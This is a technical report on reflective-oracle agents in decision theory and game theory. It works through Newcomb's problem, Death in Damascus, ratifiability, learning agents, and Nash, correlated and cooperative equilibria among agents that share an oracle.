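Let $V(a)$ be the expected utility of the outcome of $W_A(a)$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent should take the action with the higher value. Like reflective AIXI, it uses a comparison machine, here called $E$, which outputs 1 with probability

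$$P(E=1)=\frac{1+V(1)-V(0)}{2}$$

and takes whichever action the oracle returns in answer to a single query:

$$A = O(E,\tfrac12)$$

$E$ contains $W_A$, which may contain $A$, which contains a query about $E$. This circularity is harmless because $A$ makes one oracle call and halts, without ever running $E$, so other programs can safely run $A$.

Suppose action 0 pays 20 dollars and action 1 pays 15. Dividing by 20 gives utilities of 1 and 0.75, so $E$ outputs 1 with probability 0.375. This is below one half, so the oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the 20 dollars.

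Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that $A$ always returns an action that maximizes expected utility if and only if the oracle satisfies the reflective conditions for the query $(E,\frac12)$. The argument is the same as for reflective AIXI's machine $D$, and the oracle may again randomize if the two actions are equally good.

The proof works for any counterfactual program that halts and returns an outcome. Fallenstein and colleagues call the result causal decision theory because they intend $W_A$ to describe causal effects, but the proof never uses this. In philosophy, a *dependency hypothesis* is an account of how everything the agent cares about depends on its acts. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) defines causal expected utility as an average over such hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. The one-shot agent computes the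 same kind of average, but its designer decides how outcomes depend on its acts.

### Newcomb's problem when only the act changes

Fallenstein and colleagues do not work through Newcomb's problem, so this report applies their definitions to it in the calculations below.

Let action 0 be taking one box and action 1 be taking both. Write $\text{pay}(b,a)$ for the payoff when the prediction is $b$ and the act is $a$. The predictor forecasts the choice by running the agent's program, so the world is

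$$W() = \text{pay}(A(),A())$$

The predictor makes the first call and the agent makes the second. They send the same query to the same oracle, but the oracle answers each call independently.

A causal decision theorist holds the prediction fixed, because the act does not cause it. The *act-only* counterfactual program therefore replaces the agent's call and leaves the predictor's call alone:

$$W_A(a) = \text{pay}(A(),a)$$

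Let $x$ be the probability that the predictor's call returns "both boxes". As for any CDT agent, two-boxing is worth 1,000 dollars more than one-boxing, whatever $x$ is. Dividing by the largest payoff, 1,001,000 dollars, puts utilities between 0 and 1 and makes the difference about 0.001, so $E$ outputs "both boxes" with probability about 0.5005.

That probability is barely above one half, but the reflective conditions require the oracle to answer "both boxes" every time the probability exceeds one half, however slightly. The predictor's call gets the same answer, so the predictor leaves the closed box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and receives 1,000 dollars. If the open box held only one dollar, $E$ would output "both boxes" with probability 0.5000005, and the agent would still be certain to take both.

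The agent takes both boxes even though its hypothesis about the world is correct. $W$ describes the world exactly, including the predictor, and the agent can use the oracle to find out that $x$ is 1 and that the closed box is empty. With that box empty, the most it can get is 1,000 dollars. Ordinary AIXI, by contrast, might take both boxes because it has no hypothesis containing the predictor.

### Newcomb's problem when the prediction changes too

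A designer could also reason that the predictor runs the program $A$, and that if $A$ returned "one box", it would do so wherever anyone ran it. The *linked* counterfactual program therefore puts $a$ in both places:

$$W_A(a) = \text{pay}(a,a)$$

One-boxing is now worth 1,000,000 dollars and two-boxing 1,000. $E$ outputs "both boxes" with probability about 0.001, so the oracle must answer "one box". The predictor's call returns the same answer, so the closed box is full and the agent receives 1,000,000 dollars. A single reflective oracle can serve both this agent and the act-only agent, since it satisfies the conditions for every query at once. The agents differ only in that the designer replaced one call to $A$ for the act-only agent and two for this one.

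In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend the reasoning behind the linked program under the name *functional decision theory* (FDT). An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision algorithm produced a different output everywhere it runs. Levinstein and Soares describe FDT as very similar in structure to CDT, and say the main difference is what each theory takes to depend on the choice. The two oracle agents differ in the same way.

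FDT does not treat every correlation as a dependence. In one of Levinstein and Soares's examples, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at the agent's eye color. A program for this predictor contains no call to $A$, so there is no second call to replace. The act-only and linked programs are therefore identical, and both agents take both boxes.

A designer can't always tell which calls to replace. A predictor might run a rewritten version of $A$ that behaves identically, or a slightly simplified version that usually agrees with $A$. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that FDT needs both an account of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output and a measure of similarity between algorithms, and that nobody has a full theory of either. In the simple Newcomb program, the designer avoids the problem by marking both calls by hand.

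The condition $W() = W_A(A())$ might seem to settle which program is right. The act-only program always satisfies it, because putting $A()$ in place of $a$ restores the original program, with its two independent calls. The linked program instead makes one call and uses the answer twice. If $A$ takes both boxes with probability $x$, the payoffs have these probabilities:

| Payoff in dollars | True world | Linked program, given $A()$ |
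|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $(1-x)^2$ | $1-x$ |
| 1,000 | $x^2$ | $x$ |
| 1,001,000 | $x(1-x)$ | 0 |
| 0 | $x(1-x)$ | 0 |

The columns agree only if $x$ is 0 or 1, so the linked program meets the condition only when the agent's choice is deterministic. In Newcomb's problem, the linked agent's choice is deterministic because the oracle must answer "one box". Each program therefore meets the condition for the agent that uses it. The two programs give different outcomes for the action that the agent does not take, but the condition does not test those outcomes.

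### Death in Damascus

The linked program can fail the test only if the agent randomizes. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a problem that can make an agent randomize. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He may stay or travel to Aleppo, and he dies if he and Death are in the same city. Death has already predicted the man's choice and decided where to go. Once the man settles on either city, he has reason to prefer the other.

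In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays more under either prediction. Here, the better action depends on the prediction, and it is always the one that Death did not predict. Suppose that surviving is worth 1, dying is worth 0.2, and travelling costs 0.2:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.2 | 1 |
| Travel | 0.8 | 0 |

Suppose Death predicts by running $A$, and the agent uses the act-only program. If $A$ returns "stay" with probability $s$, Death is in Damascus with probability $s$. Staying is worth $0.2s+(1-s)=1-0.8s$, and travelling is worth $0.8s$.

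The oracle can't always answer "stay". If it did, staying would be worth 0.2 and travelling 0.8, so it would have to answer "travel". It can't always answer "travel" either, because staying would then be worth 1 and travelling 0. It may randomize only if the actions are equally good, which requires $1-0.8s=0.8s$, or $s=0.625$. The agent therefore stays with probability 0.625, and its expected utility is 0.5. Death goes to the right city with probability $0.625^2+0.375^2$, or about 53%.

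The agent stays in Damascus more often than it travels because travelling reduces its payoff. Death is in each city with the same probability as the agent. If the agent chose each city half the time, staying would be worth 0.6 and travelling 0.4. The two actions are equally good only when Death, and therefore the agent, is more likely to be in Damascus.

Levinstein and Soares reach a similar result in a version where survival is worth 1,000 dollars and the journey costs one dollar. They follow the philosopher James Joyce's account of how a causal decision theorist deliberates. Suppose the agent begins 90% confident that it will stay. Staying then looks worth 100 dollars and fleeing 899, so the agent becomes more confident that it will flee, which makes Death more likely to be in Aleppo and fleeing less attractive. The two options look equally good once the agent has revised its confidence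 that it will stay to 50.05%. An oracle agent with these payoffs would also stay with probability 0.5005. This is its actual chance of staying, whereas in Joyce's account the number is a belief that the agent reaches by deliberating. The oracle agent does not deliberate, because a reflective oracle is already at the equilibrium.

With the linked program, the agent compares staying and being met, worth 0.2, with travelling and being met, worth 0, so it always stays, and Death always finds it there. Levinstein and Soares's FDT agent also stays, to save the fare. Linking the prediction to the act raised the agent's payoff in Newcomb's problem from $1,000 to $1 million, but here it lowers expected utility from 0.5 to 0.2. The act-only agent survives nearly half the time because the predictor's call and its own call can return different answers, a possibility the linked program leaves out.

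The linked program still meets the condition $W()=W_A(A())$ because the agent always stays. Without the travel cost, the condition might fail, because staying and travelling would both be worth 0.2 under the linked program and the oracle could break the tie with any probability. If it answered "stay" half the time, the agent would actually survive half the time, with an expected utility of 0.6, but the linked program would give it no chance of survival.

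### Ratifiable choices

A choice is *ratifiable* if it still maximises causal expected utility given that the agent has decided on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea to make EDT give the same recommendations as CDT, and causal theorists later adapted it. One-boxing is not ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, because deciding to take one box is evidence that the closed box is full, in which case taking both would pay 1,000 dollars more. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent that decides on it expects the closed box to be empty and gains nothing by leaving the open one. In Death in Damascus, neither city is a ratifiable choice, but tossing a suitable coin is, provided that Death can't predict how it lands.

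The act-only agent's choices match these verdicts. The reflective conditions let the oracle return an action only if it is optimal given the probabilities of the oracle's own answers. A predictor that runs $A$ draws its forecast from the same probabilities, so the comparison already includes what the agent's choice reveals about the prediction. Fallenstein and colleagues cite James Joyce and Allan Gibbard, who used ratification to justify equilibria in which players randomize. They describe the reflective conditions as similar constraints that apply globally. The conditions cover all queries at once, so they also apply when the world contains several agents.

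Suppose the man in Damascus tosses his coin and it lands on the side for staying. If staying isn't ratifiable, he may now wish he were going to Aleppo. Frank Arntzenius holds that this regret counts against the rationality of staying, and Joyce disagrees. The regret doesn't arise for the oracle agent, because the oracle answers each call independently. The answer "stay" therefore gives no information about the answer Death received. The probability that Death is in Damascus is still 0.625, and staying and travelling are still worth 0.5 each.

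In this situation EDT and CDT also agree, because the agent's act provides no further evidence about the prediction. Some defenders of EDT have argued that this is generally true of agents who know their own minds. They argue, as Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, that the correlation between an act and a prediction must arise from something in the agent, presumably its beliefs and desires. As the agent deliberates, it learns what these are, so its act gives it less and less new information. Huttegger says the theories still conflict when agents expect not to be fully effective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may also disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

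An oracle agent knows its own action probabilities exactly, and a predictor that uses the same oracle can know no more about them. But the argument for agreement does not settle Newcomb's problem, because EDT compares expected outcomes conditional on each action, and the act-only agent takes one box with probability zero. Ordinary conditional probability is undefined in that case.

### Learning agents and ratifiable policies

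Ratifiability also limits what some learning agents can do, even when they have no counterfactual program. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that estimate the average reward of each action and increasingly often take the action with the highest estimate. The rewards may depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds 5 and the closed box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability $p$, the predictor fills that box with probability $p$.

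For any $p$, one-boxing earns an average of $10p$ and two-boxing earns $10p+5$. The policy earns an average of $5+5p$, so always one-boxing is the best policy. But the agent estimates the value of each action under its current policy, so it always values two-boxing higher by 5. If it converges to two-boxing, it earns 5 per round instead of 10.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's policy converges and its estimates become accurate for every action, the final policy must be ratifiable, meaning that it takes only actions with the highest expected reward given that the agent is following that policy. Like the act-only agent, the learner compares actions while its policy, and therefore the prediction, stays the same. But if it stops trying an action, its estimate for that action can stay wrong. A weaker version of the theorem then applies, which requires only that the actions the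 agent does take have equal expected rewards. Every deterministic policy meets this requirement, including always taking one box.

A ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards and the transitions between states depend continuously on the agent's policy. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as does the existence proof for reflective oracles. But a learning agent may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy. In a version of Death in Damascus without a travel cost, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional exploration, never adopts this policy, so its own policy never converges. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose evenly among the actions, but agents that use a smoother rule tend to move away from that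 policy when they come close to it. The oracle agent doesn't have to find its equilibrium by trial and error, because the definition of a reflective oracle guarantees that the agent is already in equilibrium.

A ratifiable policy is not always the best one, even if it randomizes. In Death in Damascus with the travel cost, an agent that stays with probability $s$ has an expected utility of $1.8s-1.6s^2$. This is highest at $s=0.5625$, where it equals 0.50625, slightly more than the oracle agent's 0.5. But with that policy, staying is worth 0.55 and travelling 0.45, so a causal decision theorist would want to stay every time. Aryal and colleagues take the results of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate whole policies directly.

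### Whether a predictor can foresee a random choice

Death is a good predictor in the original story and a perfect one in many later versions. Against the oracle agent, Death is right 53% of the time. Levinstein and Soares object to solutions that rely on a predictor like this. They argue that Death would not be the perfect or nearly perfect predictor that motivates the problem if the agent could randomize in a way that Death can't foresee. In their version, the agent may toss a mental coin, but Death can predict the result. The causal decision theorist therefore dies every time, and in nearly half of cases also pays a dollar to go to Aleppo.

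One reply is that Death already knows the probability of each of the oracle agent's actions, which is as much as any program can know before the agent acts. An oracle machine could predict every action only if the agent acted deterministically, and in Death in Damascus the act-only agent would then do the opposite of what Death predicted. Bell and colleagues prefer predictors that know only the agent's probabilities for the practical reason that a computer program can act at least pseudo-randomly, while someone with its source code may still be able to work out how likely each action is.

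They also note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor instead forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. These versions are equivalent to an ordinary decision problem in which the reward depends only on the action. With a perfect predictor, this is the problem the linked program describes.

Using the agent's probabilities more cleverly doesn't help Death. If the agent stayed in Damascus with probability 0.625 regardless of what Death did, Death could always go there and be right 62.5% of the time. Suppose instead that Death queries the oracle on whether the agent stays with probability above one half, and goes to Damascus if the answer is 1 and Aleppo if it is 0. If the agent stayed more than half the time, Death would certainly be in Damascus, so the agent would always travel. If it stayed less than half the time,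 Death would certainly be in Aleppo, so the agent would always stay. The only consistent result is that the agent stays exactly half the time.

Death's query is then at its threshold, so the oracle may randomize there too. It must send Death to Damascus with probability 0.625 for the agent's two actions to be equally good. Death is now right half the time, which is less often than when it ran the agent. The agent's expected utility is still 0.5. If the oracle could not randomize at the threshold, the agent would have no ratifiable policy against a rule that switches abruptly like this one.

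How badly CDT does in these problems depends on what the predictor can foresee. Levinstein and Soares describe a version with a third option, climbing Mount Olympus. If Death is there, the climber gets to speak with the gods, which is worth 500 dollars after the cost of the climb. If Death is elsewhere, the climb is worth −1. Either city would be worth 1,000 if Death were on Olympus, so climbing is dominated, and a causal decision theorist never climbs. Against a perfect predictor, the causal theorist dies in one of the cities and gets nothing, while an FDT agent climbs and gets 500. An act-only oracle agent would choose each city half the time and survive half the time, for an average of 500, the same as the FDT agent.

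Arif Ahmed proposed a harder case for CDT in 2014. Travel to Aleppo is free, and for a small fee the agent can let a random coin choose the city. Death can predict everything except how the coin lands. Buying the toss raises the chance of survival from about zero to one half, but CDT appears to reject it. In Levinstein and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000 and the toss costs $1, so a causal decision theorist values the toss at $499. They always value at least one of the two cities at $500 or more.

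Wolfgang Schwarz, in the blog post *Dicing with death* (2017), distinguishes four cases by what Death can foresee. An agent that can't decide between the cities must end up in one of them somehow, and Death may or may not be able to predict which. With survival worth 10, death worth 0 and a fee of $d$, the average payoffs at first appear to be:

| What Death can predict | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
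| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | $5-d$ |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | $5-d$ |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT does better only in the third row, which is Ahmed's case. The oracle agent is in the first row. The oracle's answer resolves the agent's indecision, and a program that forecasts in advance can't predict that answer any better than it can predict the coin, so the agent has no reason to pay for a toss. CDT does well here because the oracle gives the agent free randomness that Death can't foresee. This doesn't answer Ahmed, who assumes the agent must pay for such randomness.

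Schwarz argues that the zeros for CDT in the last two rows are misleading, because CDT does not recommend staying undecided if Death can predict how the indecision will end. An undecided agent would certainly die, so going straight to either city would look better. But settling on one city makes the other look better, and settling on the coin makes it look better to skip the coin and save the fee. In Ahmed's case, neither a choice nor a state of indecision is stable. Schwarz, who defends CDT, finds this awkward and suggests the theory may need a further rule for choosing among unstable options.

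## Games between agents that share an oracle, including exact copies

The one-shot agent's world can contain other agents of the same kind. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium if they all use the same reflective oracle. The proof requires no separate theory of how players reason about each other. Each agent treats the others, including exact copies of itself, as programs running in its world, just as it treats a predictor. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both copies defect.

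### From one agent to several

Suppose $n$ agents with programs $A_1,\dots,A_n$ each choose action 0 or 1, and an oracle machine $F$ turns their actions into an outcome:

$$W() = F(A_1(),\dots,A_n())$$

Each agent $i$ has its own utility function $u_i$ and its own act-only counterfactual program $W_i(a)$. This program puts $a$ in place of agent $i$'s call and leaves the other agents' calls alone. As before, the agent has a comparison machine $E_i$, and it acts on the oracle's answer to one query:

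$$A_i = O(E_i,\tfrac12)$$

The machines refer to each other in a circle, which is harmless for the same reason as with one agent.

Let $s_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ takes action 1. Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that $(s_1,\dots,s_n)$ is a Nash equilibrium of the game if and only if the oracle satisfies the reflective conditions for the queries $(E_1,\frac12),\dots,(E_n,\frac12)$.

Policies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player gives positive probability only to actions that maximize its expected utility against the others' policies. The expected utility of $W_i(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ against those policies, because $W_i$ does not change the other agents' calls. By the single-agent theorem, $A_i$ returns only maximizing actions if and only if the oracle is reflective on $(E_i,\frac12)$. Applying this to every agent proves the result.

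The theorem also explains where the randomness in an equilibrium comes from. In matching pennies, the oracle must give each of the two possible answers to each player's query with probability one half. With any other probability, one player would have a definite best reply, and the other would then want to change its move.

Classical game theory starts from a list of players. Here $F$ could be a simulation of a whole physical world in which the agents' programs run somewhere, and an agent could reason about it without first separating the players from other objects. This removes a difficulty that *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes. A theorist can make a single agent larger than its world, but not when the world contains other agents of the same size. However, to write $W_i$, the designer still has to mark which call in the world program belongs to agent $i$.

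Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to games with many steps. They construct an algorithm that takes the programs of all the players and returns a program for each player's best reply. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there are then players whose programs are best replies to one another. Each of them acts optimally after every history, including histories that never occur, so together they form a *subgame perfect* equilibrium. These players know each other's programs and have nothing to learn about each other.

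### From equilibria to oracles

Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game with fixed rational payoffs is what the agents play under some reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove a stronger form of their existence theorem, which says that however we fix the oracle's answer probabilities on some queries, there is an oracle that has those probabilities and is reflective on all other queries. If we fix the answers to the players' queries at the equilibrium probabilities $s_i$, the resulting oracle is also reflective on the players' queries by Theorem 4.1, because the $s_i$ form an equilibrium.

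Many reflective oracles correspond to each Nash equilibrium of a given game, because oracles that agree about that game can differ about others. Taylor describes the correspondence as one-to-one, which is not strictly correct.

Theorem 5.1 builds part of an oracle from a game. It applies to a finite set of $n$ queries if the machines in them call the oracle only on queries in the set, and at most $B$ times each. The game has $n(2B+1)$ players, and in any Nash equilibrium, the probabilities of $n$ of them are valid answer probabilities for the queries.

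For the liar machine $L$, which outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer about itself, $n$ and $B$ are both 1, so the game has three players. The *main player* stands for the oracle's answer to $(L,\frac12)$. If it chooses 0, it earns the threshold, one half. If it chooses 1, it should earn the probability that $L$ outputs 1. That probability depends on how often the oracle answers 1, so a *copy player* provides an independent sample of the main player's behavior. When the main player chooses 1, it earns 1 if the copy player chose 0, and 0 otherwise. If both choose 1 with probability $x$, choosing 1 earns the main player $1-x$ on average, and the only equilibrium is $x=\frac12$.

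An *auxiliary player* forces the main player and the copy player to choose 1 with equal probability. The copy player earns 1 for matching the auxiliary player's choice. The auxiliary player earns 1 when its choice matches the main player's and differs from the copy player's. If the copy player chose 1 more often than the main player, then the main player choosing 0 and the copy player 1 would be more likely than the reverse, so the auxiliary player would always choose 0. The copy player would then also always choose 0, which contradicts the assumption that it chose 1 more often. The same reasoning rules out the copy player choosing 1 less often.

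A machine that calls the oracle several times needs several copy players, since the calls are independent. With this construction, any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can calculate this finite part of an oracle.

### Two copies in the prisoner's dilemma

Exact copies share one program, $A=O(E,\frac12)$. Let action 1 be defecting, and write $\text{pay}(a,b)$ for a player's payoff when it plays $a$ and the other plays $b$. From one copy's point of view, the world and the act-only counterfactual program are

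$$W()=\text{pay}(A(),A()) \qquad W_A(a)=\text{pay}(a,A())$$

This has the same form as the Newcomb program, with the other copy's call in the predictor's place. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting is better by 1 whatever the other copy does. Dividing the payoffs by 3 puts utilities between 0 and 1. $E$ then outputs "defect" with probability 2/3, so the oracle must answer "defect" every time. Each copy gets 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

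Each copy defects even though it can find out that the other will certainly make the same move. As in Newcomb's problem, the cause is the counterfactual program, which keeps the other copy's call in place while the agent considers cooperating. If the designer writes the linked program $\text{pay}(a,a)$ instead, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1, so both copies cooperate.

Taylor mentions her early attempt to define such an agent with an oracle. She found it unsatisfactory because the agent treated its decision as determining only the actions of exact copies. Two players whose programs are equivalent but not identical would gain nothing from it.

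### Why copies can only reach symmetric equilibria

A reflective oracle assigns one answer probability to each query, so two copies that send the identical query $(E,\frac12)$ take action 1 with the same probability $x$. In a symmetric game, they can play only equilibria in which both players use the same probabilities. At least one such equilibrium always exists, because a reflective oracle exists and must assign some probability to the query.

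The copies' actions can still differ, because the oracle answers the two calls independently. The argument fails if the queries differ at all. If one program contains an extra instruction that does nothing, its comparison machine is different, and the oracle may answer the two queries with different probabilities where the reflective conditions allow it. An input that specifies whether each copy is on the left or the right has the same effect, because the input is part of the query.

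The restriction makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, whose only equilibrium is symmetric. It matters in the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach a narrow bridge and each may press on or yield:

| | Other yields | Other presses |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2, 1 |
| Press | 1, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which one driver presses and the other yields, but copies can't play either because they press with the same probability. If that probability is $x$, pressing earns $1-x$ and yielding earns $0.6(1-x)+0.2x = 0.6-0.4x$. If $x$ were 0, pressing would be better, and the oracle would have to answer "press". If $x$ were 1, yielding would be better. The oracle may randomize only if the two payoffs are equal, which requires $x=\frac23$.

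Each copy therefore presses two thirds of the time and earns 1/3 on average, and the two collide with probability $\frac23\times\frac23=\frac49$. If both always yielded, each would earn 0.6. But that isn't an equilibrium, because a driver who expects the other to yield earns 0.4 more by pressing. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the act-only program makes each copy evaluate switching to pressing as if the other would keep yielding.

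### The oracle decides which equilibrium the agents play

A symmetric game can also have several symmetric equilibria. Suppose two copies each choose A or B. Each earns 1 if both choose A, 0.5 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently.

Let $x$ be the probability that each copy chooses A. Choosing A earns $x$, and choosing B earns $0.5(1-x)$. Three values of $x$ are consistent with the reflective conditions:

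| Probability of A | Value of A | Value of B | Probability that $E$ outputs A | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 1/3 |

The reflective oracle determines which row describes the agents' play, not their programs, beliefs or utilities. With one oracle they always choose A, and with another they always choose B, even though both know that A is better for both of them. In the last row they choose different actions 4/9 of the time.

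Game theorists call the problem of predicting which equilibrium players will reach *equilibrium selection*. The definition of the one-shot agent leaves this to the oracle, and the agents agree on an equilibrium only because they share the same oracle. A shared oracle therefore lets players predict each other and also selects their equilibrium, which players in the real world would have to do by convention, communication or luck. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify.

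Some standard ways of ruling out equilibria carry over to oracles. According to the *MIRIx Stanford report* on a May 2015 workshop, one can add a little noise to every oracle call and keep only the oracles that are limits of reflective oracles for the noisy programs. This corresponds to *trembling-hand perfection*, which discards equilibria that depend on nobody ever making a mistake. In the coordination game, this test doesn't rule out always choosing B, because if the other player chooses A by mistake 1% of the time, B still earns 0.495 and A only 0.01.

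Researchers have tried two larger changes to the oracle: correlating its answers, and selecting an oracle whose equilibria are good for the players.

### Correlated oracles

An ordinary reflective oracle randomizes separately for each call, so it doesn't give agents a shared random signal. Such a signal can help players coordinate, as a traffic light does for drivers. Robert Aumann studied these signals in 1974 and introduced the *correlated equilibrium*. A device draws an action for every player from a joint distribution they all know, and shows each player only its own action. *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* explains that in a correlated equilibrium, no player can raise its expected payoff by choosing a different action from the one it is shown.

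In chicken, suppose the device tells one driver, chosen at random, to press and the other to yield. A driver told to press expects the other to yield, so pressing earns 1 and yielding earns 0.6. A driver told to yield expects the other to press, so yielding earns 0.2 and pressing earns 0. Both therefore obey, they never collide, and each earns 0.6 on average instead of 1/3.

The participants in the Stanford workshop first tried to produce this by drawing one complete, deterministic oracle at random and keeping the reflective conditions almost unchanged. They got a weaker condition, called a *joint Nash equilibrium*. It requires each action to be best against the overall distribution of the other players' actions, ignoring what a player's own action reveals about them. In chicken, it allows two drivers to press together two thirds of the time and yield together otherwise. The condition holds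 because pressing and yielding are equally good against a driver who presses two thirds of the time. But in this arrangement both drivers always press at the same time, and the average payoff is only 0.2. The report attributes the problem to the causal counterfactuals in the players' queries.

*A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* corrects the definition by conditioning on the answer. A complete oracle is still drawn from a distribution, but it now answers queries about which of several options has the highest expected value. The distribution is reflective if every answer with positive probability is correct under the distribution conditional on that answer. In the bad chicken arrangement, the other driver certainly presses conditional on the answer "press", so yielding would be better and the distribution isn't reflective.

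The post proves three results for a finite set of machines that provably halt. A reflective distribution always exists. Reflective distributions form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is also reflective. When the players in a game use such queries, the reflective distributions correspond exactly to the game's correlated equilibria.

Ordinary reflective oracles don't form a convex set. In the coordination game, an oracle that always answers A and one that always answers B are both reflective, but one that answers A half the time is not. With correlated answers, using a fair coin to send both players to A or both to B is an equilibrium.

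Convexity is useful for studying how play responds to a change in the game. Suppose each player in the coordination game receives a bonus $t$ for choosing A, whatever the other does. When $t$ is below −1, both must choose B, and when it is above 0.5, both must choose A. As $t$ rises from below −1 to above 0.5, play under ordinary oracles has to jump from B to A, because the randomized equilibrium moves in the opposite direction and so provides no continuous path. A correlated oracle can instead shift probability gradually from "both choose B" to "both choose A". *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map* proves more generally that the set of reflective distributions depends on the game's parameters in the way Kakutani's fixed-point theorem requires. The post suggests that players might therefore be able to reason about how their own policies affect the equilibrium.

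The construction doesn't directly cover exact copies, however. To avoid liar paradoxes, it forbids a machine's query from depending on the distribution of the oracle's answer to that machine. Each draw of the oracle also gives only one answer per machine, so two copies that query it through the same machine would always receive the same action. In chicken, neither "press" nor "yield" would then be a correct answer, because each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. Copies need different labels, such as left and right, before a correlated oracle can assign "press" to one and "yield" to the other.

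Even with labels, correlation cannot make the players cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If the oracle answers "cooperate", the player still earns 1 more by defecting, even when the answer makes it certain that the other player will cooperate. Under a reflective distribution, the oracle therefore never answers "cooperate". A player can learn from a correlated oracle's answer what the others will probably do, but it then compares its own actions while holding the others' behavior fixed. This is still the causal comparison, and the condition on answers is a version of ratifiability. To cooperate, a player would have to treat its own action as evidence about the other's. The Stanford report sketches an equilibrium for players that do this, though its author later thought the definition was probably wrong.

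### Cooperative oracles

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) keeps independent answers and instead chooses among the reflective oracles. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* within a set if no other outcome in the set is better for someone and worse for nobody. A *cooperative oracle* is, roughly, a reflective oracle whose outcomes are Pareto optimal for the programs involved. Programs still follow their source code, and the oracle still reports their output probabilities correctly. Pareto optimality is used only to choose among oracles that meet these requirements.

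In the coordination game, a cooperative oracle makes both copies choose A. In the prisoner's dilemma between act-only agents, it changes nothing because mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It doesn't help copies in chicken either, since they have only one symmetric equilibrium. If the drivers' programs differ, the game has three equilibria, with payoffs (1, 0.2), (0.2, 1) and (1/3, 1/3). Switching from any of these to another makes one driver worse off, so a cooperative oracle could still select the third, in which the drivers collide 4/9 of the time.

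So cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also requires different programs. Garrabrant's example is a player that cooperates with the same probability as the other player. When two such players meet, any shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent. An ordinary reflective oracle may therefore make them always defect, whereas a cooperative oracle makes them always cooperate.

A small change to the program makes the special oracle unnecessary. The modified player cooperates unconditionally with probability ε and otherwise matches the other player's probability of cooperating. When it meets a copy of itself, its probability $x$ of cooperating must satisfy $x=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)x$, and the only solution is $x=1$. But it also cooperates with probability ε against a player that always defects. According to a comment on the follow-up post *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining*, the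 research began as an attempt to remove this small loss or prove that it can't be removed. The pure matching player avoids the loss, but it needs the special oracle to cooperate with a copy of itself.

The follow-up post generalizes matching to bargaining. Each player specifies a *fair set*, the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited, and the procedure chooses a Pareto optimal outcome in every player's fair set. The sets must come from response rules that meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, which then guarantees that at least one outcome is fair to everyone. The post shows that at least one of these fair outcomes is Pareto optimal.

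In the post's version of the prisoner's dilemma, players cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$ and earn $2q-p$ and $2p-q$. If they agree to always cooperate, each earns 1. Suppose instead that each player wants to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, so that it earns 1.1 and the other earns 0.8. For every unit its own utility falls below 1.1, it insists that the other's fall 0.1 units below 0.8. The best outcome that both accept gives each a utility $u$ with $u=0.8-0.1(1.1-u)$, or about 0.77, so the players lose some utility by being greedy but still reach an agreement.

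*Reflective oracles and superationality* proposes changing only the agent's program to reach good outcomes. The agent learns both players' probabilities from the oracle, looks for a small change that would benefit both, and shifts its own play slightly in that direction. An outcome is then consistent only if no such change can improve it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leads to Pareto optimal outcomes, but the simplest version of the agent also cooperates with a player that always defects, because that outcome is Pareto optimal too. A more careful version refuses outcomes worse than it could guarantee for itself.

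The method can still get stuck at a worse outcome. In a *stag hunt*, hunting hare yields 3 whatever the other player does, hunting stag together yields 4 each, and hunting stag alone yields 0. If both players hunt hare, their total payoff falls when either or both become slightly more likely to hunt stag. They therefore never reach the better outcome, although a cooperative oracle would select it for ordinary best-reply agents.

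### What is proved about cooperative oracles

An oracle answers queries for all programs at once, and for every program with a utility function, another has the opposite one. Any change to the oracle that benefits one program therefore harms another, so every oracle is Pareto optimal. *Cooperative oracles stratified Pareto optima and almost stratified Pareto optima* gives the example of a spectator to a prisoner's dilemma who makes no choices but wants both players to do badly.

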